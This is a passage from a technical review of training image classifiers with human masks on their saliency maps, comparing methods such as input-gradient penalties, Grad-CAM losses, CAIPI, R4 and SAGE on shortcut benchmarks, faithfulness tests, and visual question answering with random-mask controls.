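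In the reversed task, the network classifies the background of the same pictures as land or water, and the relevant region is everything outside the bird's box. Because bird and background always agree in training, the two tasks have identical labels and differ only in their masks. Without an explanation loss, the B-cos network gave the waterbird/water answer for 43.4% of waterbirds on land and the landbird/land answer for the other 56.6%, so its accuracy on these images was 43.4% in the original task and 56.6% in the reversed one.

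With the Energy loss, masks on the bird raised the share of waterbird/water answers for these pictures to 56.1%, while masks on the background lowered it to 37.2%, an accuracy of 62.8% on the reversed task. The same network still gave the wrong answer for more than a third of these pictures in either task. When the ordinary network was supervised at its input, its overall accuracy on the reversed task fell from 78.1% to 75.1% with the Energy loss and to 73.7% with the absolute difference.

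### Six methods under the same tests

Friedrich and colleagues compared whole methods, dividing each into four modules: selecting examples, explaining the predictions, obtaining feedback from a person and revising the model. Their experiments always selected examples at random and used masks as feedback, so the methods differed in how they attributed predictions and revised the model. They tested the penalties, HINT and CAIPI, which adds copies of training examples with the marked region replaced. CAIPI reached 98.9% on the digits with decoy squares and 87.7% on the clothing, close to the results of the 2017 penalty on input gradients.

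Besides accuracy, they measured the percentage of the shortcut region that a saliency map highlights, counting a pixel as highlighted if its scaled saliency exceeds the average over the test maps. A lower percentage is better. The table gives the percentages for the digits under three attribution methods.

| Method | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
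| Input-gradient penalty (2017) | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Influence functions | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| Contextual decomposition | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

The penalties on input gradients and on Grad-CAM each did best on the kind of map they trained. They also lowered the scores on the other maps but left more of the shortcut region highlighted there. A comparison that uses only one attribution method therefore favours the loss trained on that method. HINT raised the Grad-CAM score from 38.7% to 46.8%, even though its accuracy on these digits was 96.6%.

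On the skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the share of the coloured patches that was highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9% and left accuracy unchanged at 88.4%. Accuracy was still higher, at 92.3%, on a test set whose benign images contained the patches. Friedrich and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that the networks still use the patches to some extent.

Three further tests covered conditions likely in practice: masks that mark only half of the region, a small number of masks, and a network that has already learned the shortcut. The next table shows the results for half-region masks on the clothing images. It lists the gain in accuracy over ordinary training, the time for 50 epochs and the value of $\lambda$.

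| Method | Gain, full masks | Gain, half masks | Training time | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty (2017) | +31.1 | +24.2 | 489 s | 100 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +20.3 | +12.4 | 284 s | 1 |
| Influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | 1,205 s | 100,000 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.4 | +16.8 | 445 s | 1,000,000 |
| HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | 341 s | 0.1 |
| CAIPI | +29.4 | +3.4 | 179 s | none |

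Ordinary training took 95 seconds. Friedrich and colleagues describe half masks as nearly as good as full ones, but on the clothing data this is true only of contextual decomposition, whose gains barely depended on the masks anyway. CAIPI lost most of its benefit with half masks because its copies still contained half of each decoy square, and that half still revealed the label.

The 2017 penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoys, while CAIPI needed considerably more. In the last test, the researchers trained networks normally for 50 epochs before turning on each method. The networks recovered with every method except contextual decomposition and influence functions. With the 2017 penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose again, probably because the added loss was suddenly very large. The 2017 penalty was the most reliable of the six methods, though it took about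 five times as long as ordinary training.

### Marking relevant or irrelevant regions

An annotator with limited time can either point out evidence that the model missed or mark regions that it used wrongly. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared these two kinds of feedback on clothing images with small bright squares in the corners. The square's corner was random in one version of the data and the same for every image of a class in the other. They trained a small convolutional network with a loss on its Grad-CAM maps, using masks of either the clothing or the squares. The Dice score measures overlap, like IoU, but divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas.

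| Data and feedback | Dice score with the clothing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random corner, none | 0.27 | 87.65% |
| Random corner, missed relevant regions | 0.44 | 85.20% |
| Random corner, wrongly used regions | 0.65 | 85.53% |
| Corner fixed by class, none | 0.21 | 88.00% |
| Corner fixed by class, missed relevant regions | 0.44 | 84.50% |
| Corner fixed by class, wrongly used regions | 0.70 | 86.21% |

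Marking the squares improved the overlap with the clothing more than marking the clothing itself, and Hagos and colleagues recommend collecting that kind of feedback. The evidence is thin, since they trained only one network per condition and both kinds of feedback lowered accuracy. The squares also seem to have done little harm, since the baseline classified about 88% of the test images correctly, compared with 58.3% on Friedrich and colleagues' clothing images, where the squares in the test images are misleading.

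The printed loss multiplies the saliency map by the mask and squares the result, so a mask of the clothing would drive saliency away from the clothing. But the overlap went up, so the researchers presumably inverted the mask or used another formula. That choice could account for part of the difference between the two kinds of feedback.

Other results are mixed on whether it is better to penalise saliency on irrelevant regions or reward it on relevant ones. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, the methods that penalised saliency on the decoy squares beat HINT, which rewards saliency on the object. But in Lee and colleagues' test of yes-or-no annotations on Waterbirds, maps that people approved helped much more than maps that they rejected. Decoy squares are unusually easy to mark as irrelevant because they have clear boundaries and a fixed size, whereas a forest or a stretch of water is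 much harder to mark completely.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, question whether the input gradient at a single image is a good enough target. It describes the network only very close to that image. A network could be insensitive to the water exactly as it appears in a training photograph and yet respond strongly to slightly brighter water. Their method, R4, therefore penalises the largest gradient it can find when the irrelevant pixels change by up to $\epsilon$. In the notation of this report, the explanation loss for an image $x$ is

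$$L_{\text{exp}} = \max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon} \big\| C \odot \nabla_x f(x + C \odot \xi) \big\|$$

Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first samples random changes, the second uses gradient ascent to search for a bad change, and the third calculates an upper bound for all permitted changes. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The "output bound" column combines the 2017 penalty with an earlier method that limits how much the network's output can change.

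| Data | No explanation loss | 2017 penalty | Output bound and 2017 penalty | R4, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoys | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with decoys | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Skin lesions with patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

The 2017 penalty improved on ordinary training in all four cases, consistent with Friedrich and colleagues' findings, but Ghitu and colleagues show that it can be improved on. On the leaves, its results had a standard deviation of 20.6 points across runs, compared with 1.1 for R4. On the skin lesions, the upper-bound version's lead over the combined method is well within the variation, although random sampling reached 78.2% there. The upper bound is also harder to use at large scale. For Salient ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Ghitu and colleagues report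 only the two approximations that need less computation.

In a smaller comparison, CAIPI did better than the 2017 penalty. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, used 1,830 COCO photographs that each show one person, with COCO's outlines of people in place of human feedback. They compared the penalty, CAIPI and a combination of the two on an EfficientNet-B0. They chose images for feedback in two ways, selecting either those the network was uncertain about or those it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. The penalty and combined rows below use Grad-CAM.

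| Method | Images chosen | Dice score with the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | | 0.316 | 74.6% |
| Penalty | Uncertain | 0.301 | 68.4% |
| Penalty | Confident | 0.328 | 71.1% |
| CAIPI, five copies | Uncertain | 0.229 | 71.2% |
| CAIPI, five copies | Confident | 0.502 | 66.1% |
| Both, one copy | Uncertain | 0.371 | 70.0% |
| Both, one copy | Confident | 0.487 | 73.3% |

The penalty barely changed the overlap with the person, while the combined method raised it substantially but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Only two settings beat the baseline's accuracy of 74.58%. CAIPI with one copy of each uncertain image reached 75.42%, and the combined method with one copy of each confident image reached 74.85% when the maps came from a module trained with the network instead of from Grad-CAM. The test set is described as having 257 images, but the baseline and CAIPI accuracies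 all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 118, so CAIPI's gain may come from a single photograph.

Neither comparison includes the Energy loss or the absolute difference, so neither tests Rao and colleagues' ranking. In both, as in the earlier studies, the result depends heavily on the method and its settings.

### How many images to annotate

With boxes for just 25 photographs, 1% of the VOC training images, Rao and colleagues raised the energy share by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. IoU was harder to improve, rising by at most 1.4 points while F1 fell by 2.5. Annotating 10% of the images gave results close to those from annotating all of them.

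*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) found much the same for a different kind of model, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can name, such as a red beak, and then derives the class from them. Masks on 5% of the training images raised the localisation score by 28.9 to 64.6 points across six datasets. With masks on 25%, the score was within 3.3 points of the result with full annotation, and accuracy stayed within 1.6 points throughout.

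Ghitu and colleagues are less optimistic about the older losses. On digits with decoys, the 2017 penalty quickly became less effective as they removed masks, while the upper-bound version of R4 was unaffected until no masks were left. This seems to conflict with Friedrich and colleagues' test, where a few dozen masks were enough for the same penalty. One possible reason is that Ghitu and colleagues reduced the general penalty on large weights in proportion to the number of masks, and they argue that the 2017 method depends on that penalty. They conclude that 20% of the masks is enough for R4 and that annotation quality matters more than quantity.

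A reasonable plan is to annotate a few dozen images first, check whether the explanation maps change, and expand towards 10% or 25% if they do. In experiments by Satriani and colleagues, annotating images that the model classified confidently and correctly was usually more useful than annotating those it was uncertain about. This is the opposite of the usual advice for collecting labels, but a mask, unlike a label, can still help when the model's answer is already right.

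### Choosing lambda

No value of $\lambda$ carries over from one loss to another. Rao and colleagues used 0.0005 to 0.005 for the Energy loss, 0.001 to 0.01 for the absolute difference and 0.000005 to 0.00005 for their version of the 2017 penalty. These ranges differ partly because the absolute difference averages over pixels and the penalty sums over them. Across Friedrich and colleagues' methods, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000, and HINT needed 1,000 on the digits but 0.1 on the clothing. When they varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1,000,000, the 2017 penalty was the least sensitive to the change. Influence functions, contextual decomposition and HINT sometimes caused training to fail altogether, and capping the explanation loss helped.

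The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the annotation budget. If only 1% of the images have boxes, the explanation loss averaged over all images is about a hundredth of what it would be if every image had them. Rao and colleagues therefore multiplied $\lambda$ by 100 on Waterbirds-100, from 0.0005 to 0.05.

Choosing among candidate values of $\lambda$ is harder than finding the right order of magnitude. Friedrich and colleagues picked the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer worked. This makes their results somewhat optimistic, and it can't be done without such images. Ordinary held-out images usually contain the shortcut too, so selecting for accuracy on them would favour a $\lambda$ that is too small.

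To choose which networks to illustrate, Rao and colleagues took those with the highest energy share among networks that lost no more than 5 points of F1. This rule is workable, but setting the tolerance requires judging how much of the original accuracy came from the shortcut.

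## Whether a better-placed saliency map shows what the model relies on

Energy share and IoU measure only how well a saliency map matches the annotated region, so a network with a high energy share can still base its answer on water in the image. If a map is faithful, changing a high-saliency region changes the network's output, and changing a low-saliency region hardly affects it. Testing this requires altering the image and observing the output, because comparing the map with a mask doesn't show how the network behaves.

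### Scoring the map that training adjusted

When researchers train on Grad-CAM maps and then score Grad-CAM maps, as the chest X-ray studies did, a higher score shows that the training lowered its own loss and that the effect carried over to new images. The score rises whether the network has stopped using the water or still uses it in a way that Grad-CAM doesn't show.

Grad-CAM can miss the water because each cell of a network's last layer depends on a large part of the image. The cell over the gull's head can therefore hold information about the sea around it. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, tested this on Waterbirds by giving a vision transformer the correct outline of each bird. Worst-group accuracy was 84.0% when they used the outline to blank out the background in the network's deep features,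 and 97.2% when they removed the background from the network's input instead. Background information in the deep features over the bird probably caused most of that gap. Yet a Grad-CAM map of the blanked features would have an energy share of 1, because nothing outside the outline remains to highlight.

Scoring with a different attribution method is a partial check. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) used the digits with grey decoy squares to test whether correcting one method's map also corrects another's. The result depended on how closely related the methods were. The 2017 penalty on input gradients reduced the share of the squares highlighted by integrated gradients from 41.3% to 0.0%, while a penalty on Grad-CAM maps reduced it only to 21.0%. Using both penalties brought it to 2.2% and the Grad-CAM share to 3.1%, but LIME still highlighted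 29.6% of the squares. Adding a third penalty, based on influence functions, lowered the LIME share only to 27.9%.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the score of the attribution method used in training is not a suitable indicator of whether the network still uses a shortcut. Their LIME results are harder to interpret, because when two maps disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The network with both penalties classified 98.1% of the test digits correctly, even though the squares there were random, and a network trained without any squares reached 98.8%. The squares barely misled the first network, so much of what LIME still highlighted may be LIME's own error.

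### Low saliency on a region the model uses

Input gradients have a more basic limitation, which a single unit inside a network can illustrate. Let $w$ be +1 when the background is water and −1 when it is land, and suppose the unit computes $\sigma(kw)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k$ sets its steepness. The gradient is

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\sigma(kw) = k\,\sigma(kw)\,\big(1-\sigma(kw)\big)$$

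| Unit | Value on water (w = 1) | Gradient on water | Value on land (w = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(2w) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| σ(5w) | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| σ(10w) | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

With $k = 10$, the gradient at $w = 1$ is about 0.0005, so an input-gradient map shows almost nothing on the water. But changing $w$ to −1 drops the unit's output from almost 1 to almost 0, and if the predicted class depends on this unit, the prediction flips. The curve is steep only near $w = 0$, where there are no training pictures.

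The table also shows how a gradient penalty can make the network rely more on the water. Making the unit steeper lowers its gradient on the training pictures and separates water from land more sharply, so the explanation loss and the prediction loss both fall. The 2017 penalty avoids this if the sigmoid is the network's final step, but not if the unit is deeper in the network, because the penalty differentiates log probabilities summed over the classes, which don't flatten out as the final sigmoid does. Integrated gradients do better. They assign about 0.5 to the water, because the unit rises from 0.5 to almost 1 along a path from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$.

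### Changing the irrelevant region during training

Heo, Piratla and colleagues make the general version of this argument in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). A penalty on saliency constrains the network at the training images, but whether the network uses a shortcut depends on how it behaves across all inputs. They trained a small network on points in a plane where only the horizontal position should matter. With the 2017 penalty, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical near every training point but curved elsewhere, so height still affected the answer. Adding a strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary.

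They also prove that in Gaussian processes, statistical models whose smoothness one can set directly, moving along the shortcut can change the output even if the gradient along it is exactly zero at every training point. The effect becomes negligible only if the model is very smooth overall, and that much smoothing can also flatten the model's response to the features it should use.

Their remedy is to change the irrelevant region during training and require the right answer anyway. With $\ell$ as the prediction loss and $C$ as the irrelevance mask, the loss for one image is

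$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + C\odot\epsilon), y\big)$$

The maximum runs over all changes $\epsilon$ that alter no pixel value by more than $\kappa$. Heo and colleagues approximate it in three ways: random changes, a search for the worst change and a calculated bound. Ghitu and colleagues later used the same three methods for the gradient in R4.

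The size of $\kappa$ matters. For the unit $\sigma(10w)$, changing $w$ by 0.5 lowers the output only from 0.99995 to 0.993, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. The change has to exceed 1 before the output falls below one half.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. In the digit data, half of each picture is a coloured decoy that corresponds to the correct label in training but to a different digit in the test.

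| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| 2017 penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Calculated bound | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and 2017 penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Bound and 2017 penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The search and the bound beat the 2017 penalty on all three datasets, although the bound's lead on the digits is very small. The leaf result is somewhat biased in their favour, because the test replaces the background with a uniform colour, which is similar to what these methods do in training.

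The digit experiment also shows that gradients track reliance poorly. Heo and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient on the decoy half of the training images. It was 0.0023 after training with the 2017 penalty and 6.7 after training with the calculated bound, almost 3,000 times as large, yet the two networks had nearly the same worst-group accuracy. The penalty seems to have shrunk the gradients on the digit as well. Dividing the decoy gradient by the digit gradient gives 0.26 for the penalty and 0.05 for the bound. This ratio favours the bound by a wide margin, which doesn't match the accuracies either.

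Changing the image works less well when the irrelevant region is large. Suppose $D$ irrelevant inputs equal the correct answer exactly, and one relevant input equals it plus noise of variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues show that a linear model trained with random changes gives each irrelevant input a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant one $K/(D+K)$. With $D = 90$ and $K = 10$, each irrelevant input gets 0.01 and the relevant one gets 0.1. A map of these weights would highlight the relevant input, although the irrelevant ones together supply 90% of the answer. A wide stretch of water could look faint at every pixel of such a map and still decide the class. This may be why combining the two methods helped so much on the digits, where half of every picture is irrelevant.

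### Deletion, insertion and region removal

Three common faithfulness tests change the image step by step in the order given by a saliency map and record the class probability.

- Deletion removes pixels from the most salient to the least. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better.
- Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is better.
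- Region removal divides the image into patches, ranks them by average saliency and removes them in that order. Researchers score it so that higher is better.

These tests measure the network's response to images that may be unlike anything in training. Painting over a gull with grey leaves a gull-shaped silhouette, and the network may recognise the shape or react to the new edges. Its predicted probability then reflects the damage to the image as well as the loss of evidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reduces this problem with a test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with values that look more like the rest of the image. Results still depend on the filling, the patch size and the order of removal.

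The tests are also harder to interpret when they compare two networks. Suppose one network recognises gulls only by the head, while another can use either the head or the wing, and both have perfectly accurate maps. Deleting the head ruins the first network's answer, but the second can still use the wing, so its greater robustness gives it a worse deletion score. The tests are more reliable when they compare several maps of the same network.

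### A brain scan study in which the measures disagree

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues measured localisation and faithfulness on the same networks in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). They trained a ResNet-50 with and without an explanation loss to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients.

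That loss uses no human masks. The researchers flip and crop each image, and the loss compares the Grad-CAM map of the altered image with the map of the original after the same flip and crop. The loss falls when these two maps are more alike than maps of different images. The researchers used radiologists' tumour outlines only to score the result, so the study applies to mask supervision only by analogy.

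| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest saliency inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Energy share | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation clearly improved. Insertion scores also improved, but deletion scores got worse and region-removal scores stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localisation separately from whether the map shows what the model relies on. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients, and every network used the same random seed, so "no consistent change" describes these results better than a gain and a loss.

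The scores for each tumour type suggest that the insertion and deletion tests partly measured what the network predicts when most of the image is missing. For the ordinary network, meningiomas scored very high on both insertion (0.96) and deletion (0.69), while pituitary tumours scored low on both (0.43 and 0.07). A network that predicts "meningioma" for a nearly blank image would produce this pattern whatever its maps looked like. With the consistency loss, insertion scores fell for meningiomas and rose for gliomas, the third type, as they would if this default prediction had shifted towards glioma.

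Better localisation may not be the right goal for describing these networks. Earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly with an energy share of at most about 5%. The maps for these tumours might accurately show that the networks rely on other parts of the scan.

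### The same tests after training with masks

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *CAMAL*, because they trained with human-verified object masks. Their loss is the average Grad-CAM saliency outside the object minus the average inside it. They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasounds and images of pets and flowers, then ran deletion and insertion tests.

The area under the deletion curve was 13.6% smaller than with ordinary training, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% larger, both of which are improvements. Localisation improved far more. On the pet photographs, for example, the IoU of a ResNet-18 rose from 10.8% to 67.2%. The paper's main reported result, a gain in faithfulness of more than 35%, comes from a comparison with networks trained on regions selected by CLIP.

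This is the best evidence here that mask supervision can improve both properties, but it has limits. Hundal and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with zeros, compared different networks and tested the same kind of map they had trained. The objects are usually near the centre of the picture, and none of the datasets contains a planted shortcut. A map that covers the pet will do well on deletion if the model uses the pet at all, even if it also uses the sofa.

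Testing an attribution method before training also does not guarantee that its maps will be as faithful afterwards. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reward a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, for a high energy share inside human boxes. They first checked their maps on the original model. Deleting the most salient 5% of pixels from captioned photographs left 71.0% of the model's normalised confidence in its own caption, compared with 76.4% for the best competing map. However, the maps count only the direct contribution of each image patch through the attention layers. Training could increase the reward by moving that contribution into the box while information from the background reaches the answer by indirect routes.

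### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Before these tests, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already questioned whether saliency maps can find shortcuts, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

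The maps usually highlighted the tag, even for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, input-gradient maps of networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps of normal networks scored 0.76. An explanation loss could therefore remove highlights from a tag that never affected the answer. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even when the researchers knew about them.

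Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For models that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with saliency maps, whether or not participants had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

Later results are more encouraging for visible shortcuts. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". The peak of its Grad-CAM map fell on that corner in 92% of test images that had no square, compared with 56% for plain saliency maps. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) averaged the agreement between maps and human masks over a whole test set. Its two digit classifiers were both over 98% accurate on images with a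 telltale coloured box, but the most salient pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for one and 4.8% for the other. The low score revealed the second classifier's shortcut without anyone having to guess what it was.

That check needs a mask of the relevant region, and it works only if the shortcut lies outside the mask. It is also no longer independent under explanation supervision, because training raises the score that would otherwise have revealed the shortcut.

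### Networks that cannot see the background

One way to address doubts about a saliency map is to build a network whose structure guarantees that the classifier uses only the regions the map highlights. Aniraj and colleagues use two transformers in sequence. The first processes the whole image and selects patches, and the second classifies the image from those patches alone, which cannot exchange information with the rest. This method reached 97.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any human masks, although ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2, a strong pre-trained transformer, already reached 95.8%.

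The guarantee covers the pixels that the second network receives, but not the reasons for selecting them. The first network could, in principle, encode the class in its selection by picking different patches of the bird depending on the background. Aniraj and colleagues note that earlier systems had this weakness, and they add losses that push the selection towards consistent parts of objects. If one of these parts is a shortcut, a user can remove it without retraining.

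In the B-cos networks that Rao and colleagues tested, the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score. But the contributions are exact only for the image they are computed on. After training with the Energy loss, a B-cos network still misclassified most landbirds on water.

### Supervision without a saliency map

Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, avoid saliency maps during training altogether. Their program makes three altered copies of each image: one with the irrelevant regions blurred, one with the relevant regions blurred and one blurred all over. It then compares the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter its final layer. Write $z$ for the embedding of the original, $z_{\text{keep}}$ for the copy that keeps the relevant regions sharp, $z_{\text{lose}}$ for the copy that blurs them and $z_{\text{blur}}$ for the fully blurred copy. The main term is

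$$\max\big(0,\; d(z, z_{\text{keep}}) - d(z, z_{\text{lose}}) + d(z, z_{\text{blur}})\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance based on the angle between two embeddings. Blurring the water should change the embedding much less than blurring the gull does. A mirror-image term starts from the fully blurred copy, and a further term makes the class probabilities follow the same pattern. The training therefore acts on the network's response to a change in the image, which is closer to faithfulness than the position of a heatmap.

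As a check, Crum and Czajka repeated the training with the human maps reversed, so that irrelevant regions counted as relevant. The table shows the area under the curve for ResNet-50 networks, averaged over five runs. CYBORG is the earlier loss that compares class activation maps with human maps.

| Training | Fake irises | Generated faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human maps | 0.878 | 0.487 | 0.832 |
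| CYBORG | 0.886 | 0.531 | 0.840 |
| CYBORG, reversed maps | 0.888 | 0.525 | 0.836 |
| SAGE | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.850 |
| SAGE, reversed maps | 0.906 | 0.577 | 0.836 |

Reversing the maps made almost no difference to CYBORG, so its small gains in this experiment apparently had little to do with where people saw the evidence. For irises and chest X-rays, SAGE depended more on the maps. But for faces, it kept 0.090 of its 0.100 gain with the maps reversed, which suggests that most of the benefit came from training on blurred copies in general.

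The blur also limits which shortcuts SAGE can address. It averages over only seven pixels in each direction, so a blurred sea is still blue. A network that recognised waterbirds only by background colour would give nearly the same embedding for all four versions of the picture, so the loss would be close to zero.

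## Effects on accuracy and reliance on shortcuts

An explanation loss can raise or lower a network's accuracy, depending on whether a shortcut the network could learn in training still works on the test images. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, and the bird alone is enough to classify 90% of images, whatever the background. The table compares three networks on test images like the training ones, on images with random backgrounds, and on images where 95% of the backgrounds are misleading.

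| Evidence the network uses | Familiar images | Random backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| None (it guesses) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Switching from the background to the bird lowers accuracy by 5 points on familiar images and raises it by 40 or 85 points on the others. Successful training should therefore often reduce accuracy slightly on familiar images.

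The last row makes the gains harder to interpret. On misleading backgrounds, a network's accuracy can go from 5% to 50% if it stops relying on the shortcut, even if it learns nothing about birds. Noise, a strong penalty on large weights or an explanation loss with badly placed masks could all have that effect. Researchers have to repeat the training with uninformative masks to find out how much of a gain comes from the annotations.

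### Random masks in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?" The main shortcut is to answer from the question alone. If "no" is the usual answer to a certain kind of question, the model can answer without using the photograph. This shortcut fails on the VQA-CP v2 dataset because its training and test sets have different answer distributions. Among its yes-or-no questions, "no" is more common in the training set and "yes" in the test set.

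HINT, which Friedrich and colleagues tested on decoy squares, comes from this field. It works with a model that represents a photograph as a set of boxes around detected objects, each described by a vector of numbers. The saliency of box $i$ for answer $a$ is the sum of the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to those numbers:

$$S(a, i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ij}}$$

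HINT ranks the boxes by how much attention people paid to them. The loss goes up for every pair of boxes whose saliency for the correct answer is in the opposite order.

*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced a second method, SCR, which also uses the saliency for wrong answers. It penalises the model if an unimportant box has higher saliency for the correct answer than an important box does. It then takes the box that contributes most to the correct answer and penalises any wrong answer for which that box has higher saliency. For example, if the image shows a man eating a banana, the box around the banana shouldn't support "hot dog" more strongly than "banana".

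Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to nine points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) checked whether the human annotations caused this gain. They repeated the training with reversed scores, which treat the least relevant boxes as the most relevant, and with random scores, either fixed at the start or redrawn in every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQA v2 is a related dataset in which the training answers are a good guide to the test answers.

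| Training | VQA-CP v2, training set | VQA-CP v2, test set | VQA v2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, reversed scores | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random scores | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random scores | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human scores | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, reversed scores | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
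| SCR, fixed random scores | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, redrawn random scores | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human scores and 8.0 with random ones. On the VQA-CP test set, none of the differences between versions of the same method was statistically significant. The versions also tended to be right on the same questions. HINT with human scores agreed with its reversed and random versions on 90–92% of test questions, and with the original model on 84%.

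Almost all of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human scores and to 66.9% with fixed random scores. On questions answered with a number, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, HINT with human scores gained less than two points. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses disrupted what the model had learned about typical answers, including its tendency to answer "no". The fall of 8 to 14 points in training accuracy fits this explanation.

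They then tried to get the same gain without masks or saliency maps. Their loss adds a second cross-entropy term to the usual one:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, y) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

Here $P$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the correct answer's. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as HINT or SCR did.

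These results count against HINT and SCR, but they don't show that supervising explanations is useless. The two losses barely changed which image regions the models relied on. With human scores, the most salient box was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. The shortcut was also in the question, so a mask on the image couldn't mark it. When the shortcut was a grey square in the image, as in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, the 2017 penalty helped far more with correct masks than with arbitrary ones.

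### VisFIS and the value of each loss term

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to find a VQA method that would pass the random-mask test. Their method adds four terms to the prediction loss. Write $x_F$ for a picture in which only the relevant boxes keep their content, and $x_{1-F}$ for one in which only the other boxes do. The terms are

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x_F), y\big), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(U, f(x_{1-F})\big)$$

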